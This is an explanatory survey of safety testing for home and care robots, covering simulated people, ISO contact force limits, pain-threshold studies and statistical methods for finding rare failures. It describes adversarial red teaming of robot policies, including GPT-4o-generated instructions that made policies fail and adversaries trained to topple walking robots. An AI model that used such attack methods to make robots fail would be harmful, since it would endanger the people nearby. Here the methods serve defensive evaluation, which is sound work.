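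Simulators for care robots model frail adults more closely. *Assistive Gym* (2019) simulates robots that physically help people, and it models the person's preferences. *RCareWorld* (2022) simulates care recipients with limited mobility, their caregivers and assistive devices, and one policy trained in it also ran on a real setup. A stiff shoulder is fairly easy to specify in such a model, but confusion or a sudden loss of balance is harder.

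### Simulated people who keep their distance

A social-force model makes simulated people react by treating them as particles that obstacles push away. In its basic form,

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + sum of the repulsions

Here τ is the time the person takes to return to the desired velocity, and each repulsion grows as a wall, another person or the robot gets closer. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses a program called HuNavSim, which combines this model with rules for choosing between behaviours.

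In the basic model, the simulated person notices every robot and moves away from it. A developer could reverse the repulsion to imitate a curious child, but would need data on real children to set the strength of the attraction. Researchers who test self-driving cars have a similar problem. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes traditional rule-based simulated drivers as "overly accommodating" and less varied than real ones.

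### Learned movement and language models

Models trained on recordings can behave in more varied ways, but not always sensibly. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) trained three neural networks to drive like the people in recordings from German motorways. The networks' crash rates in simulation were between 45% and 63%, while three rule-based drivers almost never crashed. Two of the networks still scored well on standard measures of similarity to human driving. If simulated people behave this badly, a tester can't easily tell which collisions are the robot's fault.

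Jiang and colleagues also modelled people handing over objects, representing each hand as a moving point. Some of these models react to the receiver's hand. But the receiver in the recordings was another person, so the data can't show how people move when a robot reaches towards them.

*HRIBench* (2026) generates its human movement with a model called HY-Motion-1.0, and its developers warn against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

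Language models can choose what a simulated person does next. The household-assistance study *PACT* created ten simulated people with different personality traits and long-term routines. Their patterns of intentions and tasks were distinguishable in a classification test, and their routines were more like those of real people than routines generated with a generic prompt. This is some evidence that the simulated people plan their day realistically, but it doesn't show how they would react to an approaching robot arm.

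Current models seem weak at simulating how people react to physical hazards. In *ReactHuman* (2026), seven models that process images and text mishandled about a third of the hazards. They tended to react the same way whatever the scene, and larger models did no better. A developer can prompt a model to act as a frail adult or a child, but if the simulated person always freezes, the test is little better than one with scripted behavior.

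### Comparisons with real people

Puig and colleagues compared their avatars with 30 real people, who controlled an avatar by keyboard and mouse while a robot helped them put two objects away. One robot policy had trained with a single simulated partner, and another with three. With unfamiliar simulated partners, the first succeeded in 51% of episodes and the second in 72%, while both succeeded in every episode with real people.

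The participants worked out what the robot was trying to do and changed their plans, or moved aside to let it pass. By adapting, they made up for the robot's mistakes, but a toddler would not adapt well enough to do this. The robots still collided with the avatars in 12% and 13% of episodes.

The policy trained with one partner made both real and simulated partners more efficient than the other policy did. Puig and colleagues conclude that simulated partners can indicate how policies will rank with people. The evidence is weak because two policies would rank in the same order with simulated and real partners half the time by chance, and the difference in the participants' completion times was not statistically significant.

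In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) had eight people interact in virtual reality with robots trained on the simulated people of Assistive Gym. The sessions revealed significant shortcomings in the policies that the researchers had not expected, so even a small study like this is worth running before a robot touches anyone.

Zhou and colleagues tested policies trained in HARP-Bench on a real arm, with 30 trials per condition. A policy trained without simulated people emptied a bin in 40% of trials when it worked alone, but in only 13% when a person did part of the job. Training with simulated people raised the success rate on the shared job to 33%. Policies trained either way failed every trial in which a person interrupted by inspecting or holding an object. The researchers could not measure the distance between robot and person precisely, so they left out tasks in which someone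 works nearby. The trials therefore don't show whether the simulated collision rates are accurate.

### Why predictable people make a robot look safe

In HARP-Bench, Zhou and colleagues compared two control programs that are given the position of every object. Only one also receives the simulated person's position and current activity. When the simulated person worked nearby on something else, the program with this information succeeded without a collision in 98% of episodes, and the other in 97%. The simulated person was evidently seldom in the way, so a good score on these tasks is weak evidence that a robot notices people. Over all 37 tasks, however, the program without the information hit the simulated person in 30% of episodes.

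Simulated people who always get out of the way can hide a robot's failure to brake. Suppose they step aside whenever the robot comes within half a metre, and the robot never brakes for anyone. It could pass 10,000 encounters without a collision, and the rule of three would put its collision rate below 3 in 10,000. But if one real person in 20 is looking the other way and doesn't step aside, the robot will hit about 500 people in 10,000 encounters.

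Training can make this worse, because a policy may learn to depend on its partner's habits. In Habitat 3.0, the policy trained with one partner succeeded in 98.5% of episodes with that partner, but in 51% with unfamiliar ones. Testers should keep some simulated people out of training and include some who don't notice the robot, move unexpectedly or reach towards it. They should also report results for each type separately, because an average would depend on how common each type is, which is unknown.

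### From speed to force

The best-known limits on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It doesn't apply to household robots, though ISO notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 now contains the same limits.

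ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the body part can recoil, as when a gripper knocks a hand aside. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp the body part, for example by trapping a hand against a counter. The force limit for transient contact is twice the quasi-static limit, except on the head and face, where the two are equal.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The energy that goes into the tissue must not exceed what the spring can store at the force limit F:

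½ × m × v² ≤ F² / (2k), where m = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here v is the relative speed just before contact, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(m × k)

For a hand, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list a clamping limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same stiffness and clamping limit, and a transient limit of 280 newtons. Zanella and colleagues calculate an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms for a Franka arm without a gripper. The combined mass m is then 0.54 kilograms, and the limit for a hand that can recoil is

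v = 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000) ≈ 1.4 metres per second

The same calculation for a face gives only 0.15 metres per second. Because v is a relative speed, if a person's hand is moving towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot can move towards the hand at only 0.4 metres per second.

A trapped hand can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should use the robot's whole effective mass:

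v = 140 / √(5.5 × 75,000) ≈ 0.22 metres per second

The specification instead combines the clamping force limit with the mass of a hand free to move, which permits a speed of about 0.7 metres per second. In the spring model, a trapped hand hit at that speed would experience about 450 newtons, more than three times the limit. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) identifies a related ambiguity in how to classify a very brief blow to a trapped body part, which fits neither of the specification's categories properly. The paper describes four ways of assessing such a blow.

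The formula is useful in simulation because it uses the speed before contact, so a tester does not have to rely on the physics engine's contact forces. But the tester must also know which body part the robot would hit and whether that part could recoil, both of which depend on the behaviour model.

### How researchers measured the limits

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers slowly pressed a small probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, each time until the person felt pain. The force limits have a weaker basis. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the German accident insurers' research institute set the first reference limits by searching the literature and databases for injury data.

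*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls these force limits preliminary and proposes replacements. The researchers tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For impacts, they swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms at the volunteer, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer reported pain. For clamping, an operator slowly increased the pressure with a crank until the volunteer first felt pain and pressed a switch to release it.

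The table compares the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 with the proposed limits for blunt contact, in newtons. The proposed limits are for one place within each region.

| Body region | ISO, clamping | ISO, transient | Behrens, clamping | Behrens, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 130 | 110 | 150 |
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 | 65 | 40 | 70 |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 | 280 | 80 | 110 |
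| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 60 | 90 |
| Lower arm (muscle) | 160 | 320 | 100 | 170 |
| Hand (back) | 140 | 280 | 150 | 250 |
| Thigh | 220 | 440 | 140 | 200 |

The current limits for an impact to the chest or abdomen are more than twice the proposed ones. Setting the impact limit at twice the clamping limit is about right on average, since the measured ratio between the two for blunt contact was 1.8, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across different parts of the body.

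Even the proposed limits permit some pain. Behrens and colleagues set them at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three in four volunteers would already have felt slight pain at that force. Early findings from other studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the pain limit. Contact within the current limits may therefore hurt healthy adults but is less likely to injure them.

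The effect of the same contact on a child or a frail adult is much harder to predict. Behrens and colleagues accepted only people aged 16 to 67 and excluded those whose health problems could cause complications. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 people, all men. The 29 standard places on the body don't include the eyes. The spring model also covers only the first contact, so it leaves out cases such as an older person who loses their balance after a harmless push and breaks a hip.

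The specification does not allow sharp surfaces on the robot, so its limits do not cover a robot carrying a kitchen knife. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a successor project on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025.

### Crash tests and falling humanoids

Pain tests can't show where serious injury begins. Sami Haddadin and colleagues adapted the car industry's crash tests to robotics, running robot arms into instrumented dummies. Behrens and colleagues cite the Haddadin team's 2009 work for the extreme case of a robot with unlimited mass hitting a body part that is free to move. In the spring model, the speed limit for such a robot hitting a free hand is 1.3 metres per second, barely below the limit for the 5.5-kilogram arm. Mass matters much more when the robot traps the hand, where doubling the arm's effective mass lowers the limit from 0.22 to 0.15 metres per second.

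There is little evidence on minor injuries. Zanella and colleagues point out that most injury thresholds come from dead bodies, dummies and reconstructed accidents, which don't reliably show when slight damage begins in living people.

For ordinary contacts, testers can have the real robot hit an instrument instead of a volunteer. ISO's *Robotics* (2023) describes methods for measuring the forces and pressures of such contacts, and the German insurers' institute has built a device with mechanical properties similar to those of a human body.

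A falling humanoid is a more severe case. The head of a toppling 1.7-metre humanoid can reach about 7 metres per second near the floor, more than 40 times the Franka arm's limit for contact with a face. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into 12 types. The robot fell onto a person in 18 of them and struck someone with its arm or torso in 15. Testers can use these counts to decide which accidents to test for, but not to estimate how often they happen per hour of use.

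Most newer fall tests measure damage to the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) trains a humanoid to protect its head and hands when it falls, and reports 68% lower peak contact force over more than 5,000 falls. The robot sometimes throws out an arm to absorb the energy of the fall, and that arm could hit someone standing beside it.

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) measured the pressure on a real humanoid's surface when it was made to slip, trip and lose power. Soft protectors reduced the area under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. But 10 megapascals is about twice the highest pain limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for any part of the body. A person is softer than a floor, so the pressure on them would be lower, but these tests don't show by how much. They also don't measure what the robot's weight would do to someone trapped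 underneath.

### What researchers can test with volunteers

Behrens and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee, insured the participants and began with arms and legs, which tolerate more force. On the head, they increased the impact speed in steps of only 1 centimetre per second. Their doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could affect vital nerves, so the proposed neck limits are estimates based on the temple. Nobody was injured, which was a condition of an acceptable study, so the study could not measure where injury begins.

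It would be unethical to subject children or frail adults to harder impacts to close the remaining gaps. Researchers can instead study how they move around a robot without contact, with suitable consent and supervision, or use virtual reality, which removes the physical danger. However, participants in virtual reality may stand closer to the robot than they would in a real kitchen.

Volunteers also know that a robot is about to move near them, so they are likely to watch it more closely than someone who walks into the kitchen looking at a phone. Researchers can distract them with another task, but they can't let an untested robot approach people who have not agreed to take part.

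## How can rare failures be searched for?

Tests with volunteers have to avoid dangerous situations, and ordinary simulated rollouts seldom contain them. A tester can instead use a program that chooses the conditions for each simulated rollout, measures how close the robot came to an accident, and tries more dangerous conditions next. A few hundred of these rollouts may reveal a failure that random testing would reach once in a million rollouts, but they don't show how often the failure will happen in use.

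*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks. Let x be the conditions of a rollout, such as the position of a glass and the movements of a person nearby, and let p(x) be how likely those conditions are when the robot is deployed.

- Falsification looks for any x in which the policy breaks a safety rule.
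- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that break the rule.
- Failure probability estimation calculates P_fail, the chance that the policy breaks the rule when x is drawn from p.

The number of failures a search finds depends on how good the search is as well as on the policy, so it is not an estimate of P_fail. Suppose a policy knocks a glass to the floor in 40% of rollouts when the glass stands within a centimetre of the counter's edge, and never otherwise. A search that concentrates on the edge might find 400 failures in 1,000 rollouts. If only one glass in 1,000 stands that close to the edge, the real failure rate is 0.4 × 0.001, or 1 in 2,500.

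### Choosing the next scene to test

Bayesian optimisation is useful when rollouts are slow and a few numbers describe the scene. The tester defines a cost c(x) that falls as a rollout becomes more dangerous, for example the smallest gap between the robot's arm and the glass. The search then has four steps:

1. Run a few rollouts in widely different scenes.
2. Fit a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, that predicts the cost m(x) in untested scenes and the uncertainty s(x) of each prediction.
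3. Choose the scene with the lowest m(x) − 2 × s(x).
4. Run a rollout there, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the model predicts a gap of 3 centimetres in one scene, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and a gap of 5 centimetres in another, with an uncertainty of 3. Subtracting twice the uncertainty from each gap gives scores of 2 and −1. The program tests the second scene because its score is lower: the prediction there is less certain, and the danger could be greater.

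Without further guidance, the search may settle on a glass balanced on a pan handle. Corso and colleagues describe an objective that also rewards likely conditions:

c′(x) = c(x) − λ × p(x)

A larger λ gives more weight to likelihood. Gaussian processes work poorly with many variables, so this method is better for searching over a scene's starting layout than over every movement a person makes during a rollout.

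### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for sequences of events. A second learned program, the adversary, controls the robot's surroundings and chooses a new disturbance a at every time step. In a simplified form of the reward from Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, the adversary receives

- 0 when it causes a failure
- −α − β × (distance from a failure) if time runs out first
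- log p(a) at every other step.

The penalty α is very large, so any rollout that ends in failure scores better than one that doesn't. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the rollouts that end in failure, the adversary scores best with the most likely sequence of disturbances. Suppose two sequences of three disturbances both lead to a collision. The disturbances have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first sequence, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 in the second. The total rewards are −6.9 and −8.3, so the adversary scores higher with the first sequence, which is four times as likely.

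In one of Koren and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a crossing at 11.2 metres per second, and the adversary controls a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The β term penalises the distance left between the car and the pedestrian at the end, which helps the adversary find collisions early in its training.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how the method was used to test a prototype of ACAS X, a safety system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The search found several kinds of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the case for certifying the system.

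Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can get stuck on a poor solution. They also point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit for each of the others, but many unlikely failures can still add up. If the most likely failure has a probability of 1 in a million and 1,000 others are each half as likely, the total probability is about 1 in 2,000.

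According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure. To find wider patterns, Yang and colleagues' RoboLab includes a tool that fits a model to many rollouts in varied scenes and estimates which conditions, such as a shifted camera or a distant object, are associated with failure. It also records dropped objects, gripper collisions and grasps of the wrong object, even when the task succeeds.

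### Finding faults in robot arms

In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) train a search policy to find conditions in which a robot arm fails. They first run the arm's policy under known changes, such as new colours or lighting, and record the outcomes. A network then turns each rollout's image and description into 512 numbers, placing rollouts with the same outcome close together. The search policy moves through this space without running the robot again. It earns a reward for reaching points whose nearest recorded rollout failed, and a smaller reward when that rollout is far away.

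The researchers tested the rankings on 500 pairs of conditions, each with one success and one failure. RoboMD gave the failing condition the higher risk in 81% of pairs on average across three simulated tasks. The best vision-language model did so in 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. On 21 changes that RoboMD had not seen, its accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task and policy. It also found up to 23% more distinct vulnerabilities than the vision-language models. However, it infers each outcome from the nearest recorded rollout, so it is unlikely to find a failure unlike anything in the recordings.

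A search can also vary the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task name, and asked it for instructions that would be hard for the robot to understand. Instructions that made the policy fail could then serve as examples in the next round's prompt.

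| Policy and benchmark | Original instructions | Generated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser, CALVIN | 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser, RLBench | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, SIMPLER | 76% | 31% |

Only the CALVIN test used feedback from earlier failures. In the other two, GPT-4o's first attempts were enough to cause the drop, so sensitivity to wording is common in these policies. But the success rates in the last column don't estimate how often the policies would fail with real users, who may word their requests differently from GPT-4o.

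Some of the generated instructions may also be wrong. The paper's table of the hardest instructions includes one to open a drawer fully, listed under a task that involves pushing something into the drawer. A robot that followed this instruction could fail the task's check.

The researchers also found unsafe behaviour after harmless instructions. For example, when told to rotate an object by 10 degrees and keep it in place, the robot knocked objects off the table.

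### Making a robust walking robot fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries against walking policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal. In simulation, the first adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. It made the robot fall every time, while four standard tests with pushes in the same range caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

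These results are compatible. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a fall put the fall rate under standard pushes below about 0.3%. The adversary's 100% result shows that a sequence of pushes can make the robot fall, but not how often such a sequence would occur by chance.

People had difficulty finding such sequences. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded. Their robots stayed up for an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the adversary.

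The researchers then attacked a much more robust policy from the winning entry in a competition for underground robots. This adversary could change the speed commands by up to half a metre per second and add up to 3 degrees of error to the robot's estimate of its tilt. Both the simulated and the real robot lost their balance, though an emergency stop caught the real one before it fell. When the error was limited to 2 degrees, both stayed up. Motion-capture measurements on a flat floor had shown real tilt errors of almost 3 degrees, so the attack was within a realistic range.

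*Keep on Going* (2025) uses a similar adversary on the Unitree G1 humanoid. The adversary looks for moments in a movement when the robot is easiest to unbalance and tries to make it fall with as little force as possible.

### Importance sampling

A tester who deliberately makes dangerous scenes more common can correct for this afterwards. Importance sampling draws N scenes from a more dangerous distribution q, and gives each failure a weight:

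estimate of P_fail = (1/N) × Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] × (1 if rollout i fails, otherwise 0)

In the example of the glass, suppose the tester puts it near the edge in half of 1,000 rollouts, although a glass is there in only 1 in 1,000 real scenes. Each failure near the edge has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 200 of those 500 rollouts fail, the estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. If glasses elsewhere never fall, ordinary testing would need about 625,000 rollouts for the same precision.

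That condition is hard to establish. A failure away from the edge has a weight of about 2, so a single such failure in the other 500 rollouts would raise the estimate sixfold, from 0.04% to 0.24%. By the rule of three, 500 rollouts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, which is 15 times the original estimate. Importance sampling can therefore estimate a known danger very precisely while missing a larger one elsewhere. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign that q was a poor choice.

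In theory, the best q contains only failures, in proportion to their likelihood. Constructing it requires already knowing P_fail, so practical methods approximate it over several rounds. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses this kind of estimation for all three tasks, since it finds failures in the process and can then identify the most likely one.

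### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides the path to an accident into stages. Suppose a robot carries a kettle near a person, and the stages are coming within 20 centimetres of them, within 10, within 3, and finally touching them. The probability of contact is then

P(contact) = P(20 cm) × P(10 cm | 20 cm) × P(3 cm | 10 cm) × P(contact | 3 cm)

where P(10 cm | 20 cm) is the share of rollouts within 20 centimetres that also come within 10. If each of the four factors is 0.1, the result is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The tester never has to measure anything rarer than 1 in 10.

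The computer starts with 1,000 rollouts and keeps the roughly 100 that come within 20 centimetres. It copies these until it has 1,000 again, then makes small random changes to each copy's conditions. It chooses the changes so that the copies stay within 20 centimetres and remain as varied as the assumed distribution p would make them. About 100 of the changed copies will come within 10 centimetres, and the process repeats until the last stage.

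If all the rollouts at each stage were independent, this estimate would have a standard error of about 19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 rollouts to match that error. Copies of the same rollout resemble one another, so the computer has to change each one several times. Ten changes per copy at each of the last three stages bring the total to about 31,000 rollouts, still far fewer than ordinary sampling needs.

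The method can miss an accident that develops in an unusual way. Suppose most close approaches happen because the person leans in, but most contacts happen because the policy mistakes a sleeve for a towel. The 100 rollouts kept after the first stage may contain no such mistake, and the estimate will then be too low.

### When the assumed scenes or the simulator are wrong

Both methods estimate the failure rate under an assumed distribution of conditions, p(x). If the tester assumes that one glass in 1,000 stands near the edge but the actual figure is one in 100, the true failure rate in the example is 1 in 250. Running more simulated rollouts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Corso and colleagues explain that p(x) can come from data or from expert judgement. A tester may have little more than judgement to estimate how often a child reaches towards a robot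 arm.

Simulator errors can multiply across the stages of splitting. If each of the four stages has a real probability of 0.2 rather than the simulator's 0.1, the true rate is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 16 times the estimate. Testers can check the early stages with a real robot and a dummy because close approaches are fairly common, but the final stage is harder to check because it depends on rare contact. In ManiGuard's altered tableware scenes, only the real robot broke safety rules, so no method of sampling the simulator would have revealed the real rate.

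### Predictive red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately looking for conditions in which a system fails or behaves dangerously. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict how a change in a robot's surroundings will affect its success rate without building the changed scene. Their system, RoboART, works from edited photographs:

1. An image generator edits pictures from the start of ordinary rollouts, for example to add a person or change the lighting.
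2. A vision-language model chooses the best of four versions, or rejects them all if none shows the requested change.
3. The policy's own network processes the picture, and a program measures how far the resulting internal values are from those for familiar pictures.
4. The program flags the picture as an anomaly if this distance exceeds a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary pictures flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate. The prediction for a changed scene is then

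predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged

The RoboART study tested two object-grasping policies on a real arm under 12 changed conditions, with more than 500 trials in total. Both policies succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. For one of them, changing the table's height by a few centimetres reduced success to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more than the person.

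The method's predictions were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Part of this error is chance, because each real success rate came from only about 20 trials. The method is accurate enough to show which changes need real tests, but far too coarse to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

RoboART also measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. Sagar and colleagues point out that policies can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones. RoboART uses only the first image of each rollout and can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier cup.

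### Veo's safety tests

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, from Google DeepMind, extended this idea from single pictures to whole rollouts. The researchers generated pairs of tabletop scenes and instructions, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a critic to keep only pairs where the scene contained a hazard, the robot needed both the image and the instruction to recognise the danger, and something was ambiguous or a person was within reach. For example, the instruction might be to pick up "the bottle" when there are several and one is unsafe to handle.

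The researchers left out requests that are dangerous whatever the policy does, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter could refuse those before the robot moves. For the remaining scenes, they ran the policy in the video model and looked for unsafe behaviour. They then used props to reproduce selected faults on the real robot, including the ones involving the hand and the laptop.

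The study presents examples but does not report how many generated hazards were false alarms, so the method's reliability is unknown. A scene that looks safe in the video still needs testing, because this video model does not simulate contact reliably.

### Does the search find real dangers?

A search for rare failures may exploit a simulator's errors, just as a policy trained in the simulator can. In RoboTwin 2.0, for example, a search for violent accidents might keep finding the false contact that threw a can out of its basket. It might also find realistic physical effects in scenes that would not occur in a real kitchen.

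The search can be limited to plausible conditions. Shi and colleagues limited both the size of each disturbance and how quickly it could change. They also penalised abrupt changes, because their adversary otherwise switched back and forth between extremes, which real tilt errors seldom do. Comparing the limits with measured errors justifies them much better than judgement alone. But strict limits can exclude a real danger that nobody expected.

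Repeating the failure on a real robot is better evidence, if the tester can do it safely. But a few successful trials don't show that the simulator was wrong. If the policy fails 30% of the time in a scene, three trials will all succeed about 34% of the time.

Human reviewers can discard impossible scenes and check whether an instruction describes the right task. Shi's volunteers were poor at finding failures, but judging one that a program has found is easier. Reviewers also need the simulator's physics records, since a false contact may not be visible in the video.

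### Repairing a fault and searching again

Training on the failures a search finds can improve a policy. Sagar and colleagues raised one policy's accuracy from 68% to 93% by training it on 1.3 gigabytes of data chosen with RoboMD. Training on all known failures used 9 gigabytes and reached only 85%. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART rated worst, and success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

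The old failures are then a poor test of the new policy, because it has trained on them. In a simulated experiment, Shi and colleagues first trained a policy to withstand an adversary that pushed the robot sideways in one direction only. A new adversary that could push in both directions made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing it the other way.

They also retrained the competition policy, using adversarial disturbances in 5% of its simulated training. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. This is good evidence that the retraining worked against disturbances of that kind, but the tests did not include, for example, a broken motor or a person grabbing the robot's leg.

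## How much testing is enough for a robot that may be sent anywhere?

A search for rare failures covers only the conditions its designers let it vary, and nobody can list every condition in every home. Developers of driverless cars have a similar problem on public roads. They usually state in advance where and when the car may drive itself, and test it only for those conditions.

### The operational design domain

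SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). *Setting AI in context* (2022) explains that the standard also defines the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which developers design a system. An ODD can include limits on location, weather, time of day and type of road. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, provides a common hierarchy of these conditions and a format for writing them down.

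Suppose a driverless van may use three types of road, in dry weather or rain, by day or night. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The developer can run 300 trips in each and see which ones still lack tests. The count is imperfect because "rain" includes both drizzle and cloudbursts. If the developer excludes snow, nobody has to test how well the van drives in it, but the van must recognise snow and stop safely. The standard ISO 34503 does not cover test procedures or how to monitor such conditions.

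A Level 5 car has an unlimited ODD, and so does a home robot that accepts any instruction. A tester can't count the possible combinations of objects, rooms and requests because they are endless, and can't weight them by frequency because nobody knows how often customers will make a given request, such as asking the robot to carry a lit candle. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds that classical robot safety often relies on limits fixed in advance, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, while the hazards in open-ended settings depend on context. For example, a movement that is safe for handing a kettle to an adult is dangerous if a toddler is reaching for it.

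### Ten factors with five levels each

Suppose a tester settles for ten factors, such as the object, its position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction, and chooses five levels of each. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At three minutes per trial, trying each combination once would take one robot about 56 years of nonstop work.

Software testers avoid this by covering small groups of factors. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, one or two factors trigger most software failures, and six or fewer trigger nearly all of them. A tester can therefore build a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of levels for any two factors (or three, or more) appears at least once. The table shows how the number of tests grows for ten factors with five levels each.

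| Factors covered together | Combinations of levels | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |

Practical arrays are larger than these minimums, but a few dozen tests are enough to cover every pair. Such a set can easily miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine, such as a robot that drops a cup only if the cup is glass, the sun is low and the instruction includes "quickly". Forty tests cover at most 4,800 of the 15,000 three-way combinations, or 32%. In a review of earlier studies of software, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that testing all pairs could find between 50% and 97% of faults. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors.

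Robots are harder to test this way than most software. A software fault usually appears every time its conditions occur, but a robot policy may fail in only 20% of attempts under the same conditions. Catching that failure at least once with 95% probability takes 14 attempts, so 40 tests become 560 trials, or 28 hours of robot time. The levels are also only samples, so a policy that handles five cups may still fail with others. The method also can't reveal a failure caused by a factor that the tester left out.

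Some evidence suggests that the effects of different factors roughly add up. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the object's position, the table height and the camera position for a real arm. They tested every valid combination on three tasks, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each. Changing two factors at once lowered the average progress score by roughly the sum of their separate effects. If this held for ten factors with five values each, the average score in all 9,765,625 combinations could be predicted from 41 numbers, a baseline score and the effects of four changes to each factor.

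Liao and colleagues also replayed their results to test whether a program could choose informative trials. With 60 to 80 chosen trials, its predictions were typically as accurate as those from 100 random ones. Choosing trials this way helps find where a policy performs poorly. But an average score barely changes if one rare combination of conditions makes the robot pull a pan off the stove, so finding that the conditions' effects on the average roughly add up is only weak evidence that no such combination exists.

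### Which factors should a tester choose?

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) offer a systematic way to choose which changes to test. They start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and ask whether a change affects the camera image, the instruction or the movement required. A plate of another colour changes only the image, and "put the orange object on the plate" changes only the instruction. A heavier carrot changes only the movement, while a carrot in a new place changes both the image and the movement. Combining these three effects gives 2³ − 1 = 7 categories, which they divide into 22 kinds of change.

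They tested three VLAs at a toy kitchen sink on 13 of these kinds of change. They used four base tasks and 55 altered versions, and ran each five times with each policy, for 885 trials. All three policies struggled with most kinds of change, and especially with changed instructions, although each contains a language model. Training one of them on a much larger collection of robot data raised its average success from 22% to 48% on changes that affect both image and movement. The larger collection did not significantly help with new camera angles, new object shapes or instructions that identify an object by its position relative to another.

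Results for one kind of change sometimes poorly predicted results for another. Across models, the average correlation was 0.84 between results for different visual changes, but −0.07 between results for different changes to the instruction alone. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models. Still, a tester who tries only a few synonyms has little reason to assume that the policy will understand a spatial description such as "the cup behind the jug".

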